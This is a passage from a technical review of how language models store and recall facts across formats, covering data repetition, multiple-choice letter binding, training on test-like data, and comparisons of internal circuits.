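The upper threshold appears to be a limit on capacity, because the later layers can turn only a limited number of vectors into the right stored probabilities. In a simplified version of the circuit, removing one layer from the part that retrieves the probabilities lowered the threshold by a factor of ten. Gibson and colleagues estimated the figure of 7,000 by extrapolation, since they couldn't train a model indefinitely to see whether it would eventually memorise.

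Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived from theory when each strategy should appear. Their documents come from $D$ topics, each with its own probabilities for the $V$ words in the vocabulary. The general method estimates a word's probability from how often it has appeared in the document so far. If it has appeared $c$ times among $t$ words, the estimate is

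$$\frac{c+1}{t+V}$$

The specialised method learns the probabilities of every topic and works out which topic the document belongs to. After training on $N$ documents of $T$ words, an ideal learner's average loss exceeds the best possible loss by approximately

$$\frac{D(V-1)}{2NT}$$

once there is plenty of data. The numerator $D(V-1)$ is the number of values the learner has to estimate, and $NT$ is the total number of words. With 512 topics and 32 words in the vocabulary, there are 15,872 values to learn. Specialising therefore requires far more than 15,872 words of training text, and twice as many topics would require twice as much text.

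The amount of data needed to learn the general method doesn't depend on the number of topics. More topics lengthen the period in which the general method is ahead, but a large enough model will eventually specialise on any finite set. The small transformers that Cagnetta and Christensen trained followed these predictions and got worse on new topics as they specialised. Raventós and colleagues saw no such reversal above their threshold. A capacity limit like the one Gibson and colleagues found could explain the difference.

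In all of these experiments, the prompt contains enough information to work out the answer. But a model can't work out what Soken studied from a prompt unless it has learned the fact, so it still has to store facts. A general rule can only replace separate ways of retrieving them with a shared one, as seems to have happened in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with celebrities. The thresholds support the idea that many varied examples favour such a rule, but they don't show how many a language model would need.

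### Repeating documents

These experiments mostly generated new sequences for each task. Web corpora also repeat text, and the effect depends on what exactly repeats:

| What repeats | Example | What changes each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A document | 100 websites copy the same article about Soken | Nothing |
| A fact | An article, an interview and a forum answer all mention Soken's degree | The wording and often the format |
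| A template | 100 composers' degrees appear in the same sentence frame | The fact |

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, measured how much exact copies in the training data harm a model. They pretrained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on educational web pages. In each run with repetition, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once, and 10% from a smaller pool of repeated documents. They kept these shares fixed and changed only the size of the pool, so a smaller pool meant more copies of each document.

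The damage was greatest at intermediate pool sizes and numbers of copies. The largest model did worst with about 155 copies of a pool of 4.5 million tokens, and the smallest with about 1,400 copies of a pool of 50,000 tokens. A tiny pool is easy to memorise and takes up little of the model's capacity, while a large pool with few copies is almost like new text. A pool between these extremes is large enough to use a lot of capacity and repeats often enough for the model to memorise it.

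At the worst setting, loss on new text was 1.0–4.2% higher than without repetition. Even a small reduction in loss takes a lot of computation. Chudnovsky and colleagues estimate that the largest model did only as well as one trained without repetition on 67% of the computation. They base the estimate on a curve fitted to just six models, so the 67% figure is less certain than the existence of a worst setting.

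They found a similar peak in a simple linear regression, which helps explain why copies are different from new examples. Every document has accidental features. If the accidents in $r$ different documents are independent, each with variance $\sigma^2$, they partly cancel out when added together. In $r$ copies of one document, the accident is the same each time:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{sum over } r \text{ documents})=r\sigma^2,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{sum over } r \text{ copies})=r^2\sigma^2$$

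When only one document mentions a fact, that document's style is also an accident in this sense. Repeating the document strengthens the link between the fact and the style but adds no examples that would weaken it. However, Chudnovsky and colleagues measured only the overall loss on new text, not recall in other formats.

Repetition can also have benefits. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters got better at predicting new children's stories when the training data repeated a set of similar stories, but they also memorised the repeated ones. According to the literature review in *FictionalQA* (2025), repetition reliably makes text easier to extract word for word, and models do better on knowledge tests about things their training text mentions often, but too much repetition harms overall performance.

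### When a rewording acts like a copy

Whether two documents count as duplicates also depends on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 web documents and altered each one by translating it, deleting some words or changing the capitalisation. They then compared the gradients of the original and altered documents. A gradient gives the direction that training on a document would move the model's parameters. In weak models, a document and its translation often had gradients no more alike than those of unrelated documents, but in more capable models the two gradients were much more similar.

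This measurement bears directly on the empty cells in an exposure table. If a model takes a small training step of size $\eta$ on document $x$, the loss on another document $x'$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \ell(x')\approx-\eta\,\langle g(x),\,g(x')\rangle$$

where $g$ is the gradient of each document's loss. When the gradients point in similar directions, training on one document also improves predictions on the other. The results therefore suggest that capable models transfer more of what they learn from one version of a text to another. But Kazdan and colleagues compared whole documents, not individual facts, and none of their changes turned an article into a story or a question.

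Kazdan and colleagues emphasise the drawback. If two documents change the model in the same way, the second adds less new information. In their simplified theory, $n$ versions of a single document are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)}$$

independent documents, where $\rho$ is the average similarity of their gradients. With 24 versions and a similarity of 0.1, this gives about 7.3. With a similarity of 0.5, it gives only 1.9. Rewording a text may therefore do less for a capable model than for a weak one, both because that model needs it less and because it gets less from each version. A later section compares paraphrases with genre rewrites.

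One study used exact copies as a worst case for rewordings, because the researchers could not train models large enough to test how rewordings affect pretraining. They drew training documents at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million, so smaller pools meant more repetition. Small pools hardly affected the smallest models, but the harm increased with model size. Experiments on small models can therefore underestimate how much repetition will hurt a large one.

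### Repeating facts and templates

More copies of a fact help a model remember it, but the size of the corpus and when the copies appear in training also matter. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. They added book passages, biographies and benchmark questions, and randomly chose how many times each would appear (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256). With the same number of copies, models memorised a text better when the rest of the corpus was smaller. Models could also forget texts that appeared only early in training.

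The added texts made up at most 0.08% of the corpus and did not reduce general performance. This doesn't contradict the results of Chudnovsky and colleagues, whose repeated documents made up 10%. Wei and colleagues assigned the number of copies at random, so researchers can use the suite to separate the effect of repetition from differences in how easy sentences are to memorise. The suite also includes models trained on paraphrases of the added texts, and one benchmark both as completed sentences and as multiple-choice questions.

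Repeating some facts much more often than others can use up capacity needed for the rest. *Cram Less to Fit More* reports that models recall fewer facts than they have room for when the training data contains more information than they can store, and that very uneven repetition makes this worse. On partly synthetic data, limiting the number of facts and evening out their frequencies raised accuracy to the capacity limit. Facts repeated equally often can still appear in too few formats. In Behnia and colleagues' data, every fact appeared equally often at every diversity level, but recall still failed when each fact had too few templates.

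A document can also recur without giving the model the same prediction task each time. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), von Arx and Dieudonné pretrained two matched 3-billion-parameter models on data that included book excerpts repeated 1 to 128 times. One model was trained on the excerpts in their normal order. The other had to fill in a missing middle part, which was in a different place in each copy. This second model therefore had different text to predict the same words from each time, unlike a model trained on Allen-Zhu and Li's fixed biographies.

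Repeating a template can help or harm recall, depending on what else the template contains. Those biographies made facts hard to retrieve, while fixed positions made Behnia and colleagues' facts easier to recall in new pairings. The difference probably lies in the text between the name and the answer. In the biographies, this text contained other clues to the person's identity. In Behnia and colleagues' sequences, it was random background, so the source was the only reliable clue to the target, which the template kept in a consistent place.

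## Learning to answer multiple-choice and other question formats

A model can have a fact available and still answer wrongly because it can't handle the question's format. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* with questions whose answers are given in the prompt. In one prompt, they state that corn is yellow, ask what colour corn is, and list four options: A for yellow, B for grey, C for blue and D for pink. Every model they compared could write "yellow" when the question came without options, but some couldn't reliably answer "A" when the options were included.

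To answer with a letter, a model has to do four things:

1. Read the options.
2. Identify the one with the right content.
3. Find the letter attached to it.
4. Output that letter.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) named the third step symbol binding. Open questions and most ordinary prose don't involve it, so a model could learn many facts with little practice at it.

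### Scoring the answers or choosing a letter

Researchers can also run a multiple-choice test without letters. They show the model only the question and calculate how probable it finds each answer as a continuation. This is usually known as the cloze method, although the model doesn't have to come up with an answer of its own. For an answer $a$ with $n$ tokens and a question $q$, the probability is

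$$P(a\mid q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_\theta(a_i\mid q,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

Long answers tend to get low probabilities because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which are below 1. Robinson and colleagues describe two common corrections. One takes the $n$-th root of the probability, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The other divides the probability by that of the same answer after the word "Answer:" alone, so that an answer doesn't score higher just for being a common phrase.

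Suppose the question is what Masayoshi Soken studied, and a model gives these invented probabilities:

| Answer | Tokens | Probability after the question | $n$-th root | Probability after "Answer:" alone | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Music composition | 2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 40 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 50 |
| Law | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 5 |

Chemistry, the right answer, has the highest score by raw probability and by the ratio, but music composition has the highest score by the $n$-th root. The selected answer therefore depends on the correction as well as on what the model has learned.

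In the lettered version, the prompt lists A for music composition, B for chemistry and C for law, and the researchers compare only the probabilities of the three letters. The length and wording of the answers no longer distort the score, and the model can compare the options with each other. But a model that favours chemistry, the correct answer, gets the question right only if it also links chemistry to B.

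GPT-3 often failed to connect an option's letter with its content. When Robinson and colleagues gave it a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, it chose A, for pizza. When they reversed the order, it still chose A, which was now French beans.

They measured this kind of consistency by presenting each question with its options in every possible order:

$$\text{consistency}=\frac{\text{orders in which the model picks its most frequent answer}}{\text{all orders}}$$

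A question with four options can be presented in 24 orders, and a model's consistency is the share of those orders in which it picks its most frequent answer. A model that always responds "A" scores 25%, because each answer is listed as A in six of the orders. The measure ignores correctness, so a model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 100%. On 100 science questions, GPT-3 scored about half as high as two models that OpenAI had fine-tuned from it, Codex (on computer code) and the largest InstructGPT (on following instructions).

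Robinson and colleagues then compared the accuracy of the two methods. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using whichever version of answer scoring worked best for each model and test.

| Test | GPT-3, scoring answers | GPT-3, letters | Codex, scoring answers | Codex, letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions (OpenBookQA) | 57.4 | 41.4 | 65.6 | 83.0 |
| Story endings (StoryCloze) | 76.4 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 97.4 |
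| Reading comprehension (RACE-m) | 57.2 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 89.2 |

On the science questions, training on code raised the answer-scoring result by 8 points and the letter result by 42. Codex is unlikely to have learned that much science from Python files. Robinson and colleagues suggest that code gives practice at symbol binding, because programs constantly use short labels to refer to other content. But GPT-2, a much smaller model, stayed close to 25% consistency even after fine-tuning on code.

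InstructGPT scored 36 points higher than GPT-3 on the same questions when the models answered by letter, but only one point higher when the text of each answer option was scored instead. So GPT-3 probably already had much of the necessary knowledge but failed to use it when answering by letter.

Neither letters nor answer scoring always gives higher scores. On MMLU, one model in *Models Know Models Best* (2026) scored 45–47% with letters and 35–38% with answer scoring. Another scored 32–42% with letters and 34–38% with answer scoring.

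### From content to letter inside the model

Models that can answer with letters seem to choose an answer and produce its letter in partly separate steps. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B as they processed school science questions. Right after the last option, a probe could already predict which of the four options the model would choose.

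At that point the models might have represented either the winning option's letter or its position in the list, since A normally comes first and B second. Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters and leaving the answer texts where they were. After the last option, the probes could still identify the winning option's position but not its new letter. Just before the model answered, they could identify the letter but not the position.

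Probes show only that information is present. To test whether the models used it, Wong and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activations from one prompt into another. Copying it at the end of the options barely affected the answer, but copying it at the last token before the answer had a large effect. The early signal fits a two-step process, but it may be a by-product of the computation that determines the answer.

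Wiegreffe and colleagues studied the last step using questions that a model answered correctly with the right option in different positions. They replaced the activations at the final token of one version of a question with those from another, one layer at a time. In the 32-layer OLMo 7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, replacing the output of layer 24 switched the answer to the other letter. A single attention head, one of the parallel units that move information between positions, caused most of this effect. In later layers, only one to four heads out of 32 did much to promote a letter. The same layers mattered for the colour questions and for harder tests, so the model seems to use the same procedure across subjects.

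When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, OLMo first favoured A, B, C and D, although none of these letters was in the prompt, and switched to the correct set only at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B did something similar. Both models had apparently learned to favour the usual letters, and had to correct for this when a prompt used different ones.

### When small models learn to use letters

The colour questions also show when a model learns to use answer letters, because it can't fail them for lack of knowledge. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested versions of the base model OLMo 7B saved during pretraining. Its accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. It still did poorly on harder tests at that stage, so the ability to use letters came before much of the knowledge and reasoning that those tests require. With further training, the gap between its scores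 for the right letter and the others kept growing.

Small models can take much longer. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (Podolskiy, Molokov and colleagues, 2025) cites SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that beat chance on the lettered version of MMLU only after 6 trillion tokens. When its developers scored the answer texts instead, its performance levelled off much earlier.

Podolskiy and colleagues also compared several small models before and after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses). The scores are for the lettered version of MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%.

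| Model | Pretraining tokens (trillions) | Base model (%) | After instruction tuning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 | 23.0 | 39.8 |
| Gamayun 1.5B | 2.6 | 43.9 | 46.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 | 31.2 | 45.6 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 | 50.1 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18 | 60.0 | 59.7 |

Gemma and Llama improved by 14 to 17 points. Instruction tuning uses far less text than pretraining, so the improvement more likely came from learning to express facts acquired in pretraining than from learning so many new ones.

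According to Podolskiy and colleagues, models trained on more than 10 trillion tokens show no such improvement because they already learned the format in pretraining. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo 2 had no gap after 4 trillion tokens, while Llama 3.2 had a large one after 9 trillion.

Differences between versions of Gamayun suggest that the kind of text matters. An earlier version of the base model scored 29.0%, and the score rose to 43.9% after its developers added instruction data to pretraining. They also increased the share of mathematics and general-knowledge text late in pretraining, which may explain part of the gain.

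Gamayun's later fine-tuning used about 380,000 multiple-choice questions that another model wrote from web documents. The questions varied in labels, punctuation and answer form, and used only content already in the pretraining data. The aim was to teach the format without teaching new facts.

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (November 2026) describe a 3-billion-parameter model that needed even more direct help. They pretrained it on about 54 billion tokens of educational web text, a small amount by current standards. When they asked earlier versions for a single letter, they tended to get a paragraph that contained the right answer.

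Castillo and colleagues therefore added 36,000 synthetic examples to the fine-tuning data. In one example, the model sees four short sentences labelled A to D, then one of them again, and must give its label. This requires no recall or reasoning, so the example trains only the link between an option's content and its letter.

Their account comes from developing the model rather than from a controlled comparison, and it leaves two possible explanations. The model may have been unable to find the right letter, or it may have ignored the instruction to reply with only the letter. If the model writes a paragraph that contains the right answer, we can rule out a lack of knowledge, but we still can't tell which explanation is correct.

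These are all small models. Large ones now have little trouble with letters, as GPT-5's stable results on Ku's law-school questions suggest.

### The same data with different random seeds

More training on a format doesn't always produce gradual improvement. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) varied how much multiple-choice data a model was trained on and repeated each experiment 80 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

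Training a large model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so the experiments started with the pretrained Qwen2.5-0.5B. Its last attention layer and its output layer were reset to random values, and the whole model was then trained on a mixture of news articles and MMLU training questions.

| Share of multiple-choice data | Results across 80 seeds |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | Most models score near 0% on MMLU |
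| 10% | One group scores near 0%, another 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All models score around 25% or more |

A model that scores near 0% does far worse than guessing because it doesn't produce a valid letter at all. A score of 25% means that a model has learned to reply with a letter but may still be guessing. Only a higher score shows that it has recovered some knowledge.

With 10% multiple-choice data, two models trained on the same mixture could end up on opposite sides of this divide, so the average over all seeds would describe neither group. Zhao and colleagues also found the split in the models' loss on the test, so it isn't just a product of marking answers as right or wrong. The ordinary training losses, however, formed a single smooth cluster.

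The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B scored roughly at chance or better with every seed at 10%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model's size, but they also trained it for five passes over the data instead of two.

The experiment tests relearning, because Qwen2.5 could already answer multiple-choice questions before the reset, which removed the parts closest to the output but left most of the network intact. The 10% figure is specific to this setup, and a model learning the format for the first time might need a different share of practice data.

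Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in small models that they trained from scratch. The models learned to turn statements into questions, for example "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Every such pair in the training data fits two rules, moving the main verb's auxiliary (here, "does") or moving the first auxiliary in the sentence. The rules give different results for a sentence like "The unicorn that can fly does sleep". On test sentences that separate the rules, most of the six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, although they had all trained on the same data. An empty cell in an exposure table creates the same kind of ambiguity, because two rules fit everything the model has seen and the one it learns can depend on the random seed.

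### Exam-like data and newer models

If practice with a format can raise scores this much, some of the progress between generations of models may come from exam-like training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tested this on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before November 2023 with those trained after. Around that time, developers began to report adding instruction data to pretraining, rewriting documents to resemble questions and answers, or choosing their data by its effect on benchmark scores.

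Newer models have often had more computation, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for it with the equation

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\epsilon$$

where $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, $r$ is the accuracy of guessing and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Accuracy stays at chance until $\log C$ reaches $c_e$, then rises at a rate of $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models with the same computation. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems.

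They then gave every model the same practice before testing it. For MMLU, the practice consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. Many older models rose from chance to well above it, while newer models improved much less. The difference between the generations became small and statistically insignificant.

The practice questions are unlikely to have taught the older models the facts they needed for MMLU. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that the training data supplied with MMLU focuses on reading comprehension, while the test is about general knowledge. A reading question that supplies a passage gives plenty of practice at choosing a letter but little information about subjects such as anatomy or law.

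Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also changed the format of two other tests, one on school science and one on common sense. Newer models had no apparent advantage over older ones when the researchers scored the answer texts, but did better when the same questions had lettered options, as they had on MMLU. Better knowledge should have helped in both formats, so this result is stronger evidence of a format-specific skill than the fact that the gap disappeared after fine-tuning.

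Most of these models' pretraining data is secret, so the evidence that they saw exam-like text is indirect. Fine-tuning some of the older models on practice questions created a gap much like the one between generations, and giving all of them further practice removed it. The result for mathematics needs more caution because the practice data, about 600,000 problems, could have taught the models to solve problems better as well as to recognise the format.

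The adjustment also depends on the practice data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* reports that fine-tuning one model on different reasoning datasets can produce substantially different scores.

Leaked test questions can also raise scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found base models that reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers missing from their prompts. A leaked question gives a model one answer in one format, whereas exam-like practice on other subjects helps it answer questions it has never seen. The results on the two reformatted tests suggest that practice raised the scores, because a model that had memorised the answers should usually have done better at scoring the answer texts too.

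### Missing skills and missing pairings

Both a missing skill and a format-bound fact can make a model fail in one format and succeed in another, but they should leave different patterns of errors. Suppose that a model identifies the right content with probability $k$ and can connect it to its letter with probability $b$. When it can't make the connection, it picks one of four letters at random. Its accuracy is then

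$$\text{accuracy}=bk+\frac{1-b}{4}$$

which means that

$$\text{accuracy}-\frac14=b\left(k-\frac14\right)$$

If $b$ is 0.5, the model scores 55% on a subject where it picks the right content 85% of the time, and 35% on one where it does so 45% of the time. This halves each subject's margin over the 25% expected from guessing. If $b$ is 0, the model scores 25% on every subject, however well it knows the material.

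A format-bound fact instead changes $k$ for particular combinations of fact and format. In the first section's example, the model should do well on Soken in both formats and fail on Chiang's father only in the story, the one pairing missing from training. In an exposure table, a format-bound fact affects a single cell, rather than the whole column affected by a missing skill.

Real errors won't be this regular, because $b$ can also vary with the subject. Even when OLMo could reliably bind letters to answers on the colour questions, its scores for the competing letters were closer together on harder tests.

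Putting the fact in the prompt helps to show whether a model lacks a skill that the format needs or fails to recall the fact. If the model still fails, as early versions of OLMo did on the colour questions, it lacks the skill. If it now succeeds, the problem is recall. Models with the reversal curse have a recall problem, since they can reverse a statement given in the prompt.

Training the model on the same format with different content is less conclusive. If the model then succeeds on facts left out of that training, this suggests that it lacked a skill, but the practice may also have changed how it retrieves facts. Jang and colleagues' model became better at recalling new capitals in unfamiliar wordings after practising with currencies.

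In Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, by contrast, the same practice with questions was enough for the model trained on varied biographies of each person but not for the one trained on a single fixed biography per person. Both models had the same opportunity to learn the question format, so the second failed because of how it had stored the facts.

These are therefore two separate mechanisms, although the mix of formats in the pretraining corpus can contribute to both. A model gets little practice at binding answers to letters if the corpus contains few lettered questions. It also learns few ways to retrieve a fact that appears in only one kind of document. Practice questions on any subject can teach a model to use letters, but teaching it to recall a fact in other formats requires varied text about that fact or very similar ones.

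Lettered options can also hide that a model recalls a fact only in some formats, because they let it recognise an answer that it couldn't produce, as with Calderon and colleagues' reversed questions. A large model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may therefore fail to recall the same fact when asked an open question.

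## Whether different formats use different circuits

A model that answers a question in one format but fails in another may have a separate answer path for each format, or a single path that one of the formats fails to activate. Researchers can't tell which from accuracy alone, so they look inside the model for circuits, subsets of its components and connections that reproduce its behaviour on a task. Circuits are hard to compare because a search can return different circuits for the same computation, or the same circuit for two different computations.

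### How researchers find a circuit

Each attention head and feed-forward layer in a transformer can pass information to later parts of the model. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), Rai, Geva and Yao treat these heads and layers as points in a network and look for the connections that matter for a task. GPT-2 Small has about ten thousand of these connections, and Llama-3.1-8B has about a million.

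One of their prompts is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". A corrupted version replaces the second "John" with an unrelated name, so the sentence no longer shows whether Mary or John received the drink. The search has three steps:

1. Score each connection by how much the output would change if the connection carried its signal from the corrupted prompt.
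2. Average the scores over many prompts and keep the strongest connections, such as the top 5%.
3. Remove the rest by giving them the corrupted signals, and check how well the model still does the task.

Testing a million connections one by one would take too long, so Rai and Geva's team estimates most of the scores from gradients. The last step measures the circuit's faithfulness:

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

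Here $m$ is how strongly the model favours the right answer over the wrong one, measured in logits, the raw scores the model converts into probabilities. $G$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every connection corrupted.

Suppose the whole model scores "Mary" 6 higher than "John", and corrupting every connection reduces this difference to 1. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 5, its faithfulness is (5 − 1)/(6 − 1), or 0.8. If the same circuit gives a difference of only 2 on passive sentences, and the other two differences stay the same, its faithfulness there is 0.2. Faithfulness can also exceed 1 or fall below 0.

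The choice of corrupted prompt affects which circuit the search finds. For multiple-choice questions, *Query Circuits* (2025) replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The resulting circuits mainly matched answers to their letters and included little of the factual recall. Comparing such a circuit with one for an open question would therefore reveal little about how the model retrieves the fact in each format.

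### Circuits for variants of the same task

Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit for one version of a task also works for another. They made 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax (active or passive sentences), the complexity (two people or three) or the domain (names or labels such as "Person X"). They found each variant's circuit using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant. They counted a circuit as transferring if it was about as faithful on those prompts as the other variant's own circuit, allowing for chance differences between test prompts.

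The table counts pairs of variants across GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out tasks that a model did too poorly.

| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name who received something | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Name the object in a given box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Add numbers | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continue a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (136 pairs) | 43 | 86 | 7 |

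The drop in faithfulness could be large. When a prompt listed eight objects in eight boxes, Qwen's circuit for questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the last box.

None of these variants changed the document format, for example from an encyclopedia article to a story. The box task supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, and nearly all of those changed the number of boxes or the position of the box in question. The addition variants come closest to a change of format, since they include both "10 + 50 =" and questions in words. No addition pair failed in both directions.

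The 86 one-way transfers may occur because the computation for one variant includes everything the other needs, or because the two computations only partly overlap. The seven pairs with no transfer are better evidence of different computations.

Finding one circuit for two tasks doesn't prove that the model uses the same computation for both. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. But when Rai and colleagues searched with an equal mixture of the two tasks, they got one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the separate circuits scored on their own tasks. Of its connections, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit and 28% from both. A researcher who mixed encyclopedia and story prompts could likewise find one highly faithful circuit even if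 the model used a separate path for each format.

Grouping prompts with similar connection scores before the search separated the variants in all seven pairs that showed no transfer, but for the other pairs it was not consistently better than random grouping.

### Different connections, same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied the words in a task but kept the task the same. Their prompts follow the pattern "A B C D … A B C", where the right continuation is D and each letter stands for a random word. In four conditions, the words come from a single band of frequency in the pretraining corpus. A fifth condition mixes the bands. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits.

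They compared circuits by their overlap, the number of connections in both divided by the number in either:

$$J(C_1,C_2)=\frac{|C_1\cap C_2|}{|C_1\cup C_2|}$$

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from repeated searches within a band. This could mean that the model processes rare and common words differently. If so, connections found for only one band should help mainly with that band. To test this, Makou and colleagues added those connections to the ones found in all five conditions and calculated

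$$\text{transfer efficiency}=\frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the connections' own condition}}$$

The result was 81–97%, so connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions formed a shared core that recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

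Redundancy can explain why the circuits looked different. Suppose two attention heads both carry the word to be copied, and either is enough. If a search removes the first, the output hardly changes, but the second becomes essential, so the search keeps it. A tiny difference in the measurements could lead another search to keep the first instead. The two circuits would then have different connections but do the same thing. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three searches within the same band, yet the circuits worked equally well on each other's test prompts.

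Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to give an answer memorised during training. In six models, disabling the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but spared the memorised answers, and disabling the feed-forward layers there did the reverse. These models therefore had two separate paths, and the circuit comparison detected them:

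| | Copying words from different frequency bands | Copying or recalling a memorised answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap within a condition | 0.385–0.795 | 0.789 |
| Overlap between conditions | 0.366–0.763 | 0.211 |
| Transfer efficiency | 81–97% | −6% |

These results also make one-way transfer weaker evidence of separate computations. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits for the common words reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger, which probably explains the difference. Rai and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, so something else must explain their one-way transfers, though it need not be separate computations.

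Swapping internal states between prompts can give more direct evidence. Makou and colleagues took the model's state at the end of a prompt with rare words and inserted it into a prompt with common words. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and swaps between word-frequency bands worked as well as swaps within a band. However, these figures come from late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the state may already contain the finished answer. Two different computations could produce the same answer in the same form, and ruling this out would require swaps at earlier layers. The transfer results are stronger evidence that the computation is shared.

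### Digits, number words and multiple choice

Arithmetic is a more direct test of format. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), de Varda, Pandey and colleagues gave 13 models the same 2,000 problems in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, they found the 1% of units in the feed-forward layers that contributed most to the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. The table shows the median accuracy for each format and the average overlap between its units and those for digits.

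| Format | Accuracy (%) | Overlap with the units for digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 87.4 | – |
| English words | 36.4 | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9 | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8 | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the units for digits were also among the top units for English words. Two random selections would share about 1%. Models with more overlap were also more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and in Spanish, but the trend in Italian was not statistically significant.

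The units also helped predict which individual problems a model would solve. An answer in words was almost always wrong when the units for digits contributed little to it, and more likely to be right, though far from certain, when they contributed more. Replacing the units' activations confirmed that their effect on the output predicted success.

This looks more like one path that worded problems often fail to activate than two working paths. Low overlap is hard to interpret when a model mostly fails, because the top units may only show how it produces wrong answers. De Varda and colleagues also point out that using the same units doesn't prove that a model performs the same computation. The results also may not apply to recalling individual facts, since arithmetic is a skill.

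Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, show that the same components can carry different information in different formats. They gave four models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, examples of relations such as opposites in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They added up the outputs of the attention heads that most affected the answers. For the same relation, the vectors from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal. But when they copied activations from one format into the other, the same heads still had the largest effects.

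They also added these vectors to Llama 3.1 70B's activations while it completed a prompt ending in "salty". The vector for opposites taken from open English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one taken from French questions favoured the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one taken from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. So the heads carried the format of the answer along with the relation.

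Other heads represented the relation more consistently. Their vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format the vectors came from. The model therefore had information about opposites that it could use across formats, although the heads with the largest effect on its answers represented opposites in a more format-specific way.

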